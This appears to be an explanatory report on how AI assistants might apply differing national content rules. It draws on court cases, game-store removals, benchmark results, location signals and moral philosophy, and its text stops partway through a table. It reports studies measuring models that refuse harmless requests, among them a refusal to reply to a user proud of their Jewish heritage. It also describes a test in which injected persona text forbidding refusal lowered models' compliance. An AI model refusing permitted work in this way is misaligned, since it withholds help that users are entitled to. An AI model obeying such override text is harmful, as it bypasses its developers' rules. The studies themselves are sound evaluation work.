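- Clarence Thomas wrote that publishers who send material into a community must follow its standards. If they dislike this, they should use a medium that they can aim at particular places.
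- Sandra Day O'Connor and Stephen Breyer favoured one national standard for the internet.
- Anthony Kennedy objected that the law made "the eavesdropper the arbiter of propriety on the Web". Reaching the whole world online was cheap, but reaching only one's neighbours was expensive or impossible.

Thomas also doubted that the differences between communities mattered much. The law covered only material that was in some sense erotic and had no serious value for minors, and the challengers had given no example of material whose legality depended on which community judged it. Kennedy thought Thomas dismissed the differences too quickly, but agreed that nobody could assess the problem without asking what the standards were about. Likewise, following the strictest country's rule restricts an AI system more on subjects where countries disagree more.

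The law never took effect because the Supreme Court blocked its enforcement in 2004, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union*. The Court considered filters on a family's own computer a less restrictive way to protect children, since they don't restrict other people's access.

Kennedy's objection depended on a technical limit that has mostly disappeared. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can usually estimate which country a user is in, so it no longer has to impose the most cautious community's standard on everyone. The objection still applies to models that people download, because their developers cannot confine them to one country.

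EU law lets people ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. Google removed these links only from its European sites, and later offered to hide them from anyone searching from the country where the person who had made the request lived. France's data protection authority demanded removal worldwide and fined Google €100,000. In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law required removal only within the EU.

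The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that worldwide removal would protect people's privacy best. But many countries do not recognise a right to have links removed, and the judges expected the balance between privacy and access to information to "vary significantly around the world". The public's interest in a link could differ even between EU countries, they noted. Google's victory was not complete, because the court added that EU law did not prohibit worldwide removal and that a national authority could still order it after weighing privacy against access to information.

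An Australian case was closer to game ratings. In April 2024, an attacker stabbed a bishop during a church service near Sydney. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online content, ordered X to remove 65 posts containing an 11-second video of the attack. The legal basis for the order was that the Classification Board would probably refuse to classify the video, using the same test it applies to games, which depends on what "reasonable adults" accept. X blocked the posts for Australian internet addresses. The Commissioner considered this insufficient because many Australians use virtual private networks, which make them appear to be elsewhere. She asked for the posts to be removed worldwide.

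In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), the Federal Court of Australia refused to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide a video from users worldwide. Justice Kennett agreed that the law aimed to stop everyone in Australia from seeing the video, including people using virtual private networks. But the law required only "reasonable" steps, and what X shows people in another country is normally a matter for that country's government. The order would have affected millions of people with no connection to Australia, and American courts would probably not have enforced it. The Commissioner later dropped the case, according to The Conversation's *Elon Musk says he won a battle for free speech in court*, so no Australian court ruled on the question after a full trial.

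The two duties in this case did not conflict, because removing the video worldwide would have broken no American law. Other platforms had removed it completely, and Kennett wrote that X could readily have justified doing the same. A company may therefore choose to apply one country's rule to everyone, even where that country has no power to demand it. A developer with a strictest-common policy usually can't excuse it by saying the law required it.

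### How strict rules spread through markets

Strict rules can spread without a court order. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article because companies often follow EU rules outside the EU. For example, after the EU required a common charging port, Apple put it in iPhones sold all over the world, since making a different phone for Europe would have been wasteful.

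Bradford gives five conditions for the effect, which AI meets only in part.

| Condition | Does it hold for AI assistants? |
|---|---|
| The market is too large for companies to abandon | Yes for the EU, but not for most single countries |
| The regulator has the staff and powers to enforce its rules | Yes for the EU, which has an office for AI, but not for many smaller states |
| The government wants strict rules | Yes for the EU on privacy, but other governments are stricter about political speech |
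| Companies cannot escape the rules by moving | Mostly, because the rules depend on where the users are |
| Companies cannot cheaply treat markets differently | Yes for much of training, but rarely for answers |

The last condition matters most. If a country restricts what data a developer may train on, or requires safety tests before release, the developer will probably apply the rule to the model it sells everywhere, because training a second model is expensive. The developer can much more easily confine a rule about answers to one country, using a filter or a standing instruction. The Brussels effect should therefore spread rules about how companies build models more easily than rules about the models' answers.

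Companies under the same law still have some choice about how widely to apply it. When the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead changed its terms so that the regulation would not cover about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America.

Game stores divide their markets too. In September 2026, Steam, a large online store for PC games, began asking Australians to prove they were adults by linking a credit card, which millions of them don't have (Plunkett, 2026, *Steam Is Asking Australians To Verify They're Adults*). Valve, which runs Steam, did not require this worldwide. Under a strictest-common policy, it would have, and adults without credit cards in every other country would have lost access because of an Australian rule.

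A small market can also change a product worldwide if the change costs almost nothing, as Australia did with the name of a drug in *Fallout 3*. But a developer that adopted every rule of every country, under a full strictest-common policy, would be going well beyond what market pressure requires.

### The removal of adult games from Steam and itch.io

Payment companies can impose a worldwide restriction that no government has asked for. On 11 July 2025, Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, wrote to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies. According to 404 Media, the group urged them to stop serving platforms that hosted games with themes of rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Four days later, Valve banned "certain kinds of adult content" from Steam. In a statement reproduced in Windows Central's *Steam takes down tons of porn games*, Valve explained that losing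 its payment methods would have stopped customers from buying other games too.

The smaller store itch.io went much further, hiding everything marked as adult from its search and browse pages on 23 July. Its *Update on NSFW content* (2025) gives two reasons. First, Valve approves every product page before it appears, so it could pick out particular games, whereas anyone can publish on itch.io, which had more than two million pages with unreliable labels. Second, itch.io is a small company and had little ability to resist. It had already banned *No Mercy*, the game that started the campaign, in April.

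Mastercard denied responsibility, saying in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) that it had not evaluated any game and allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly, and that Valve's payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule. PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* quotes the rule, which forbids transactions that "in the sole discretion of the Corporation" may damage Mastercard's goodwill. Valve had told the processors that it tried to sell legal games, but they rejected this answer. The games were legal in the United States, according to PC Gamer, though some may have broken laws elsewhere.

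Both accounts could be true. Mastercard may never have looked at a game, while its rule and the penalties behind it made banks and payment firms cautious. Each company in the chain then had a reason to remove more than the next one required, and developers could not find anyone who admitted to making the decision. A strictest-common policy would at least follow rules that some government had published, whereas "brand damage" has no published threshold and can become a stricter standard whenever a campaign succeeds.

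The damage was partly temporary. Buyers kept the games they already owned, and by 1 August itch.io had begun relisting free adult content, though paid content was to return more slowly, according to GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025).

Payment companies can put the same pressure on AI developers, many of whom sell subscriptions by card. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* reports that payment companies had already pushed some image models off Civitai, a model-sharing site. People had used those models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, so here the pressure protected victims whom the law in many places did not protect.

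### What extra refusals cost

Hiding every adult game was the quickest way for itch.io to be sure of hiding the forbidden ones. Something similar happens when AI models refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and researchers have measured how often they do this.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models that anyone can download. It collected more than seven million answers to four sets of prompts and used other AI models to classify each one as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. One set, OR-Bench, contains harmless requests that look risky. The table shows the results for four of the models on that set.

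| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused more harmless requests than any other model but still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so how often a model refuses harmless requests barely predicts how well it blocks harmful ones.

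Strictness may still be useful despite these results. Some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which can hide a trade-off within each model. If a developer told its model to refuse whenever in doubt, the model would probably block more of both. The percentages also come from requests chosen to be confusing, and most of the models are small and at least two years old, so everyday rates for the best current assistants are probably much lower.

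The refusals can affect the people a rule is supposed to protect. When a user wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage, Llama-3-8B declined to respond because the answer might seem discriminatory. The newer Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A developer that adopted the world's strictest law against antisemitism could make this worse if its model reacted to the topic rather than the hostility.

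Because most requests are harmless, even a small rise in needless refusals affects many people. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a stricter rule blocks another 10% of the harmful requests but also another 1% of the harmless ones. For every million requests, the rule prevents 100 harmful answers and refuses 9,990 more harmless requests. It is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is, on average, about 100 times as bad as a needless refusal. These numbers are invented, but the method shows why the same degree of caution can be sensible for some subjects but not others.

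### When strictness is worth it

Help with a biological weapon could be millions of times as bad as a needless refusal, so a strict rule easily passes that test. Countries also barely disagree about such weapons, so the strictest rule is close to what each would have chosen anyway, and applying it worldwide deprives people of little. Thomas's argument in the *Ashcroft* case works well here.

A strict worldwide rule can also be justified where laws differ, if the person harmed lives in a different country from the user. Sexual images of real people are the clearest case. As with Grok, a rule that follows the user's location doesn't protect people from users in other countries, but a worldwide ban does. The ban burdens users little, because few have a legitimate need to make such images. When an adult in Ohio plays a game with simulated gambling, there is no comparable victim.

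Children, too, sometimes lose little from excessive caution. A 15-year-old who can't use an app with loot boxes can easily find another game, and a developer unsure of the evidence might reasonably accept that loss. The developer would find it harder to defend refusing a 15-year-old sex education or political history because one country restricts it.

Supporters can also argue that one version is simpler, because the developer doesn't have to find out where users are, and a mistake about someone's location cannot expose them to content that their country forbids. But the developer still has to do most of the legal work of a localised policy, researching the law of every country it serves and revising the policy whenever one of them becomes stricter. A single worldwide policy in which the developer sets its own thresholds is simpler to write, and a new law on another continent wouldn't change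 the answers users get in Canada.

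## Can an AI system tell which country's rules apply, and follow them?

An AI company can usually guess which country a user is in, but the guess is least reliable for travellers, migrants and people who hide their location. Even when a user names the country, models often overlook its rules or misstate them. A developer can avoid some of these errors by having ordinary software read national thresholds from a table, instead of relying on the model for them.

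### Signals of a user's country

| Signal | What it shows | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Network (IP) address | Where the connection joins the internet | The user has a virtual private network (VPN) or a foreign SIM card |
| Device location | Where the phone or computer is | The user is travelling, or has switched it off |
| Account and billing details | Where the user lived when signing up | The user has moved |
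| App store | The country of the user's store account | The user kept an old account or opened a foreign one |
| Language | Which languages the user knows | The user lives abroad, or many countries share the language |
| What the user says | What the user chose to reveal | The information is old or false |

ChatGPT uses several of these. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate a user's country, state or city from the IP address. Users can also choose to share their device's location, which is off by default, and places that ChatGPT remembers from earlier conversations can influence the results. The page is about finding restaurants, news and weather, where a wrong guess does little harm, but it would matter much more if the guess decided which law to apply.

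An IP address can place a traveller in the wrong country. Motallebighomi, Veara and colleagues (2025), in *eSIMplicity or eSIMplification?*, tested 25 mobile plans, most of them for travellers, on phones in the United States. Ten gave the phone an address in another country, including Poland, Singapore and Denmark. A plan from an Irish company made the phone appear to be in China. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so a block based on addresses alone could lock out a paying customer in Chicago. The databases that match addresses to countries also disagree. Two placed one plan's address in the United States, and a third placed it in Britain.

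Other people use VPNs to disguise their location. After Britain's Online Safety Act introduced stricter rules, sign-ups at some VPN providers rose by 1,400%, according to TechRadar's *Australia expects platforms to "stop under-16s from using VPNs" to evade social media ban*. Australia's guidance on keeping under-16s off social media therefore asks platforms to check more than the IP address. AEI, an American think tank, lists location services, language and time settings, phone numbers and signs of a usual address in Australia among the suggested signals. Corrs Chambers Westgarth, a law firm, also lists VPN detection.

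Combining signals catches more evasion, but the company has to collect more data about everyone. Some products instead limit the data that AI companies receive. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai service, which gives people access to other companies' models, by default tells those companies only the date and the user's time zone and preferred units. Madrid, Berlin and Warsaw share a time zone, so a model used through Duck.ai could not apply a German rule only to users in Germany.

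Wrong guesses about a user's location cause the most trouble for small countries. Suppose a service has 100 million users in the United States and two million in Singapore, and it mistakenly places 0.2% of the US users in Singapore. Those 200,000 people would make up about one in eleven of the users who seem to be in Singapore, and a restriction meant for Singapore would apply to them too.

How far a developer should trust what users say about their location depends on why it needs to know. Someone who wants to see blocked content has a reason to lie, but someone asking how much notice a landlord must give does not, and what they say is better evidence of where they are than their IP address.

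### When more than one country is involved

Users often ask about a different law from the one that limits what a company may show them. A Brazilian on holiday in Tokyo may need Japanese law to find out whether a medicine is allowed there, and Brazilian law to answer an email from their employer. A migrant may need the tax rules of two countries in one conversation. If a landlord in Spain and a tenant in Poland use the same assistant to settle a dispute about a flat in Valencia, the flat's location probably matters more than where either person is.

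Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, can act in a different country from the user's. ChatGPT can already help users find and reserve a restaurant table, and one of the booking services it uses works worldwide, so a Londoner can book dinner in New York. In a higher-stakes task, such as advertising a flat in Berlin for a Canadian, the agent has to follow German rules on rental advertisements, even though every signal from the user points to Canada. If the agent runs on a computer in Ireland, its requests will reach the German website from an Irish IP address.

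A single country setting for each account cannot handle these cases. A developer could instead use the user's location to decide which restrictions apply, and have the model work out which country's law is relevant to each question or task.

### What models assume when nobody names a country

People often don't name their country in a question because it seems obvious to them. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested how models respond to such questions. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies. Seven models, four American and three Chinese, answered each prompt in English and in Chinese.

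Each model did this under three conditions: no added instructions, an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer. That produced 7 × 60 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who did not know which model had written each answer, labelled each one by the country whose rules it mainly described. A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the annotator on 83% of them.

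The study's headline figures are that 74.5% of answers to English prompts assumed US rules and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts assumed China's. Both come only from the condition that demanded a single answer. Combining the American and Chinese models' results for the other two conditions gives a different picture:

| Instructions | English prompts: US rules | Chinese prompts: China's rules |
|---|---|---|
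| None | 23.6% | 51.0% |
| Be helpful, direct and concise | 25.2% | 45.2% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

When models were not required to give one answer, they were about twice as likely to assume China for a Chinese prompt as the United States for an English one. With no instructions, 46% of the answers to English prompts compared several countries and another 25% were general. A developer that tells its assistant to be brief and decisive may therefore remove the caution that protects English speakers outside the United States.

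The models' choice of rules depended more on the language of the prompt than on where the model came from. When they had to give one answer in English, the Chinese models chose US rules 81% of the time and the American models 70%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 never assumed US rules for a prompt in Chinese. Choosing rules by language is especially awkward for Claude, because many people who write to it in Chinese presumably live outside China.

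The prompts contain some clues about where the user is. The Chinese ones use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and the English ones use the American spelling "labor". Someone in Taipei or London would have written them differently, and might have got different answers.

Wang and Suresh acknowledge several limits. They studied two languages and did not observe whether users noticed or acted on answers for the wrong country. Their prompts were bare phrases, whereas real users often add details and answer follow-up questions. They cannot say whether the pattern comes from the training text, human feedback, the translation or hidden instructions that the companies add. They ran the models directly or through the companies' programming interfaces, so an app that also knows the user's location might do better.

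They advise treating language as only a weak sign of jurisdiction. When the answer depends on the country and the user hasn't named one, the assistant should ask, or state at the start which country the answer covers. They accept that constant questions would be tiresome and that long comparisons of several countries are hard to read.

If telling the system which country's rules apply takes the user ten seconds, and following the wrong country's rules wastes two hours, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 1 in 720. When the guess is usually right, stating the assumption saves users even more time, because they only have to reply if it is wrong. This works less well for newcomers, who may not realise that the rules differ.

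### When the model knows the country

Telling an AI system which place a question concerns does not ensure that it will describe that place's law correctly. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 requests for legal advice on Reddit into short scenarios about housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic. Three leading models of late 2024 were told that each scenario took place in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and were asked for an answer and the law behind it. Two lawyers then looked up the laws the models had cited.

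The models' summaries of the law contained errors in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were trivial, such as citing the wrong subsection for a correct deadline. The rates for major errors alone were 24%, 37% and 46%. Newer models that can look up a statute would probably make fewer mistakes, but the ranking may well persist if it reflects how much has been written about each place's law. In the Sydney answers, summaries of Australia's national employment statute were wrong 39% of the time, and summaries of the state's tenancy statute were wrong all 32 times.

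Curran and colleagues asked the models each question ten times and found that the more often a model repeated the same response, the less likely it was to be wrong. A developer could use this consistency to decide when an assistant should send the user to an official source.

Users may also not ask about the law at all. A tourist who wants help with a packing list may not know that one item on it is illegal at the destination. Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWorld*, made an early attempt to test whether models notice such problems. They had GPT-4-turbo list customs and laws for the 50 most populous countries, checked the list with other software and local people, and built 2,342 queries from it. The queries called for four kinds of response:

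- pointing out that a plan breaks a rule in the place the user named
- covering several places where a plan could be a problem, when the user named none
- declining to compare cultures or impose one group's rules on another
- simply answering, when nothing was wrong.

All eleven models chose the right kind of response between 27% and 30% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The scores partly reflect debatable marking, because a model lost points for answering a question that compared two legal systems, even though such a question can be reasonable. The models are also long out of date.

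*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of ten countries, native speakers helped to select 20 sensitive points, five of them legal, such as laws on blasphemy or photography. When a user's short message was about the sensitive point itself, the ten leading models identified the problem 83.2% of the time. When the same point was a detail in a larger task, the rate fell to 49.9%. The models had evidently learned many rules that they failed to apply in the larger tasks.

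Recognition was highest for the United States, at 69.5%, and lowest for India, at 37.7%. Each country had only one test language, so part of the gap may be due to Hindi rather than India. For the non-European languages, the models recognised more when the researchers wrote the prompts in English, but that does little to help people who don't speak English. Most of the 27 models built locally for particular countries recognised fewer than 15% of the sensitive points.

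### Tests of Chinese and American law

Models from outside China follow its content rules surprisingly often. For *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese. The questions covered six categories, including discrimination, commercial violations and "socialist core values", and 203 of them concerned China's constitution. The researchers used three AI judges, corrected with feedback from legal experts, to decide whether each answer complied. On a sample of 249 questions, the judges' verdicts matched those of other experts 98.8% of the time.

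Five of the eleven foreign models met the study's threshold. Claude 4.5 complied on 98.3% of the questions, GPT-5.1 on 95.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 84.2%, compared with 98.0% for the Chinese model Qwen3. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on the constitution and socialist values, and narrow on commercial matters.

A model can score high without having learned Chinese law, because refusing to answer usually counts as compliance. The score also does not show whether the model would meet the limit on over-refusal in China's own standard. In a separate test, Cui and colleagues added text that gave the model a dangerous persona and forbade it to refuse. Average compliance fell from 89% to 61% for the foreign models and from 97% to 91% for the Chinese models.

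Ordinary criminal law is harder to follow than a list of forbidden topics, because it covers so many activities. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 5,747 requests for help with illegal acts, such as smuggling rice. The requests covered 269 offences and were based on situations from Chinese and American court judgments. An AI judge recorded whether each model avoided helping and whether it correctly identified the legal risk. The table shows results for four of the models.

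| Model | Avoided helping, China | Avoided helping, US | Identified the risk, China | Identified the risk, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 57% | 7% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 67% | 74% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 85% | 0.1% | 3% |

Llama was the most reliable at withholding help, but its answers almost never specified what was illegal. DeepSeek-R1 identified the risk in more than half of the cases and still often helped, so a lack of legal knowledge doesn't fully explain its failures. The Chinese and American requests come from different court cases, so a model's lower score for one country may only mean that the cases from that country were harder. The study therefore can't show whether a model would treat the same act differently under Chinese and American law, as a localised policy would require.

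### Giving the system the rule

If models have learned local rules but fail to apply them, a developer could include the relevant rule with each query. This helped only a little when Yin and colleagues tried it with GPT-4-turbo in 2024. The share of relevant rules that its answers mentioned rose from 38% to 51%, and the share of answers that were the right kind of response rose from 29% to 33%. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task chose the right kind of response 47% of the time without being given the rule.

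Newer models seem better at using a text they are given. In another part of their study, Cui and colleagues gave ten models China's whole constitution and told them to base their answers on it. GPT-5.1 and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 applied the relevant principles every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 98% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, did so 39% of the time.

The rule can also be given to a filter. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from 17 laws, drafts and guidelines on AI in 13 jurisdictions, and wrote test cases in 13 language settings. Most existing filters look for a fixed list of harms. When forbidden requests were phrased as routine professional enquiries, these filters each caught at most 21% of them, except for one that flagged permitted requests almost as often as forbidden ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a filter that reads a written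 rule, caught 72% and flagged almost no permitted requests.

That is a large improvement, and a developer can change a country's rule by editing text. But the test gave the filter only the relevant rule, while a real filter would have to find that rule in a whole national rulebook. The filter also did much worse on answers than on requests, catching only 44% of forbidden answers. Even the filter that Zhao and colleagues trained on their own data caught only 49%.

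### How much testing local rules would take

Suppose a developer has rules for R kinds of content in C countries, and its users write in L languages. It runs N test prompts for each combination, half of which the rule covers and half of which resemble forbidden requests but are allowed, so that it can detect over-refusal. If each country has its own separately written rules, the number of answers to check for each new model is

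R × C × L × N

A developer has to test every language in every country, because a Turkish speaker may be in Germany. With 40 kinds of content, 50 countries, 20 languages and 100 prompts for each combination, the developer needs four million answers.

The developer can need far fewer by borrowing the idea behind the rating boards' shared questionnaire. One part of the system labels a request or a draft answer with a content descriptor, such as "simulated gambling". Ordinary software then looks up the threshold for that descriptor in the user's country and compares it with the user's age. The developer has to test the labelling once in each language, but not once in each country:

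R × L × N = 40 × 20 × 100 = 80,000

The thresholds fill a table of 40 × 50 = 2,000 entries, which lawyers can read and software can check exactly. If Brazil changes its age threshold for loot boxes, the developer edits one entry and doesn't have to retest the model.

Some rules won't fit the table. A ban on insulting a particular king or a requirement to draw a border in a particular place needs its own tests. Even a few such rules per country quickly account for most of the work:

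| Design | Answers to check for each new model |
|---|---|
| 40 separate rules in each country | 4,000,000 |
| 40 shared descriptors with local thresholds | 80,000 |
| 35 shared descriptors and 5 purely local rules per country | 570,000 |
| 20 shared descriptors and 20 purely local rules per country | 2,040,000 |

Half of the harm types in Choi and colleagues' test of harmful requests are specific to one country. The researchers easily found enough local harms to fill that half, but they chose the split in advance, so it does not show how many local rules a developer would need. A developer could save some work by testing each country's purely local rules only in that country's most common languages, but might miss failures in other languages.

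Checking the answers takes more effort than generating them. Choi and colleagues used an AI judge for most of their marking, and it agreed with people on 88% of the cultural cases they checked, so people still need to review a sample. If they review 1% of the answers at two minutes each, the review takes about 1,300 hours for four million answers and 27 hours for 80,000. The reviewers also need to know the country. Choi and colleagues needed 20 native speakers to select and check material for ten countries, and at that rate 50 countries would need 100.

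These numbers are based on fairly crude tests. If a model passes all 50 prompts for a rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure, or 60 times as many. Few developers could run that many for every rule in every country, but with shared descriptors they could do it for the handful where a failure would be most serious.

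Sharing descriptors also makes labelling mistakes more serious. If the system doesn't recognise a slang term for a drug, it will misapply every country's threshold for drugs, just as one wrong answer on a developer's questionnaire gives a game the wrong rating everywhere.

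## Which local rules should an AI system follow?

Disagreement between countries about what people may see or say doesn't by itself show that each country is right for itself, or that an AI system should follow whatever rule applies locally. Human rights law has a more useful test for restrictions on speech. Most age limits would pass it, but a ban on criticising a ruler would fail.

### From disagreement to "each is right for itself"

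The philosopher J. L. Mackie used marriage as an example in his 1977 argument from moral disagreement. Some cultures approve only of monogamy, and others do not. If there were moral facts about marriage, some cultures would have to be better than others at detecting them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, Mackie thought it much more likely that monogamy had developed in some places and not others, and that people came to approve of the way they already lived. One could explain differences in film ratings the same way, since Swedes and Americans probably disagree about nudity because they are used to different customs, not because Swedes have discovered a fact that Americans have missed.

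But Mackie concluded that all moral judgements are mistaken, because people who make them claim an objective authority that nothing in the world has. He did not conclude that each culture is right for itself. A developer who agreed with him would have no objective moral reason to follow Brazil's rules in Brazil, or to follow its own rules anywhere.

Relativists think a judgement can be right for one group and wrong for another. Harman, a leading relativist, compares morality to motion. A passenger on a train is still relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, and neither description is more correct than the other. Harman thinks an act is likewise right or wrong only relative to a moral framework, a set of demands that people have strong reasons to follow. In his view, these reasons usually come from an implicit agreement among the members of a group.

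The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) raises two problems with basing morality on a group's agreement, and both matter for national rules. If a few members held most of the power, the others may have been prudent to accept the agreement, but that hardly gives it moral authority. A ban on criticising a king could easily have started this way. It is also unclear which group counts. A person's religious community and country may hold opposite views of abortion, and relativism doesn't settle which of them an AI system should follow.

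Wong (2023), a more moderate relativist, argues in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* that several moralities can be true, but not just any morality. Some traditions put relationships and community first, and others put personal autonomy and rights first. A morality of either kind can be true if it helps people cooperate and lead coherent lives. A morality that served only the ruler would presumably not qualify. On this view, an assistant that tells a Nigerian user to put their own wishes before their parents' is favouring one acceptable morality over another.

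### Shared values, different facts

Universalists believe that some moral standards apply to everyone. They reply that many apparent moral disagreements arise between societies that share a goal, such as promoting human welfare, but hold different beliefs about how to achieve it or live in different circumstances.

Loot boxes fit this description. Rating boards in Europe and America presumably all want to protect children from harm. PEGI gave games with loot boxes a 16 rating without hard evidence of harm, while the ESRB didn't change its ratings. Good evidence about how loot boxes affect children could bring the two boards closer to agreement. Whether to ban Nazi symbols depends more on a country's circumstances. A Peruvian can believe that Germany should have such a ban and that Peru doesn't need one, without thinking that morality differs between the two countries.

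Differences in priorities are harder to explain away. American and Scandinavian film boards may care about the same things but give different weight to sex and violence. A universalist can say that one board's weights are wrong, while Wong would accept that both could be right.

A developer should respond differently to each of these explanations. If a rule depends on a factual claim, the developer can examine the evidence, and a country's sincere belief in the claim doesn't make it true. If a rule reflects a reasonable ranking of shared values, the developer has little basis for thinking its own ranking is better.

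### Why toleration needs its own argument

Moral relativism does not imply that outsiders should respect each country's rules. In *Moral relativism*, Wong (1998) distinguishes the claim that no single morality is true from the claim that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have a different one. The second claim is itself a moral judgement, so if moral truth varies between societies, it may be true in some and false in others. A company from a society that believed in spreading free speech everywhere would be right, by that society's standards, to do so.

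In 1984, Wong suggested an extra principle to connect the two claims. Under this principle, people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them, assuming those others were rational and well informed. For example, if a society restricts its press for the good of the community, outsiders should not interfere if they can object only by appealing to values that the society rejects.

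The principle supports less deference to governments than it may seem to, because it concerns what one could justify to the people affected. A journalist might need no persuading that an assistant should be allowed to discuss corruption, even if a minister in the same country would reject every argument for it.

A universalist company may still follow a local rule it believes is wrong, because outsiders often misread a country or because a political community is entitled to make some of its own mistakes. These are good reasons to defer, but they don't apply equally to every rule.

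### Agreement for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls considered a similar problem within a single country, where citizens with different religions and philosophies must live under common rules. In a 1987 article, he described an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same political principles for different reasons. A Christian might support religious freedom because they think forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because they think the state should not judge beliefs. Unlike parties to a truce, both would keep supporting the principle even if they became strong enough to break it.

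Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). If moral beliefs around the world overlap, developers could align AI with the shared beliefs without imposing one group's values on everyone else. In a summary of the proposal, Google DeepMind (2020) calls human rights particularly promising because they have considerable international support and people have justified them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

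An overlapping consensus can support a common set of minimum rules, but it disappears as rules become more specific. People who all accept free expression may still disagree about blasphemy, and no shared principle determines whether simulated gambling should be rated 12 or 16. A consensus can also be mistaken. In 1800, the world's major traditions probably shared the view that women should obey their husbands.

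### Some room for each country, under supervision

Another middle position comes from a case about a book for schoolchildren. In spring 1971, British police seized hundreds of copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a translated Danish handbook for readers aged 12 to 18 that included frank advice about sex. The English courts convicted the publisher, Richard Handyside, under the obscenity laws and ordered the copies destroyed. Translations circulated freely in most other member states of the Council of Europe.

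In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 13 votes to one that Britain had not violated Handyside's freedom of expression. The judges found no "uniform European conception of morals". They thought national authorities were usually better placed than they were to decide what morals required, because of those authorities' "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries". The court calls this room for national judgement a margin of appreciation.

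The margin is limited. The court kept the final say on whether a restriction has a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. It also held that freedom of expression protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

The dissenting judge, Hermann Mosler, agreed that morals could vary between countries but doubted that the seizure had protected anyone, because the police had stopped less than a tenth of the copies from reaching the public. Local restrictions on AI systems can have the same weakness. If teenagers can get the answer from a rival assistant, one assistant's refusal may achieve very little.

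The judgment supports different age thresholds in countries that recognise the same basic rights. But Britain was a democracy whose courts had given detailed reasons, and an international court reviewed those reasons. In much of the world, an AI developer would be deferring to a government that nobody supervises.

Moral judgements that seem settled can also become outdated quickly. The English appeal court called the book's passage on homosexuality factual and compassionate, but worried that children might conclude such a relationship could be permanent, a concern a British judge would be very unlikely to express today.

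### The three-part test

Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty that Kaye wanted companies to follow, sets three conditions for restricting expression. The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts who monitor how states apply the treaty, explains these conditions in *General Comment No. 34* (2011).

- **Legality.** A public law must set out the restriction precisely enough for people to know what it forbids. It may not give officials unlimited discretion, so a minister's angry phone call would not count.
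- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. A restriction that protects morals may not rest on principles from only one tradition.
- **Necessity.** The state must show a direct connection between the expression and a specific threat. It must also choose the least intrusive measure that would work, and the restriction must be proportionate.

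The UN Human Rights Committee rejects the margin of appreciation for free speech, so it defers less to states than the European Court of Human Rights did in *Handyside*. The test was written for states, but a developer can use it to decide how willingly to follow a local rule. The table applies the test to four rules.

| Rule | Legality | Legitimate aim | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit on loot boxes | Yes, where a law sets the age | Yes | Probably |
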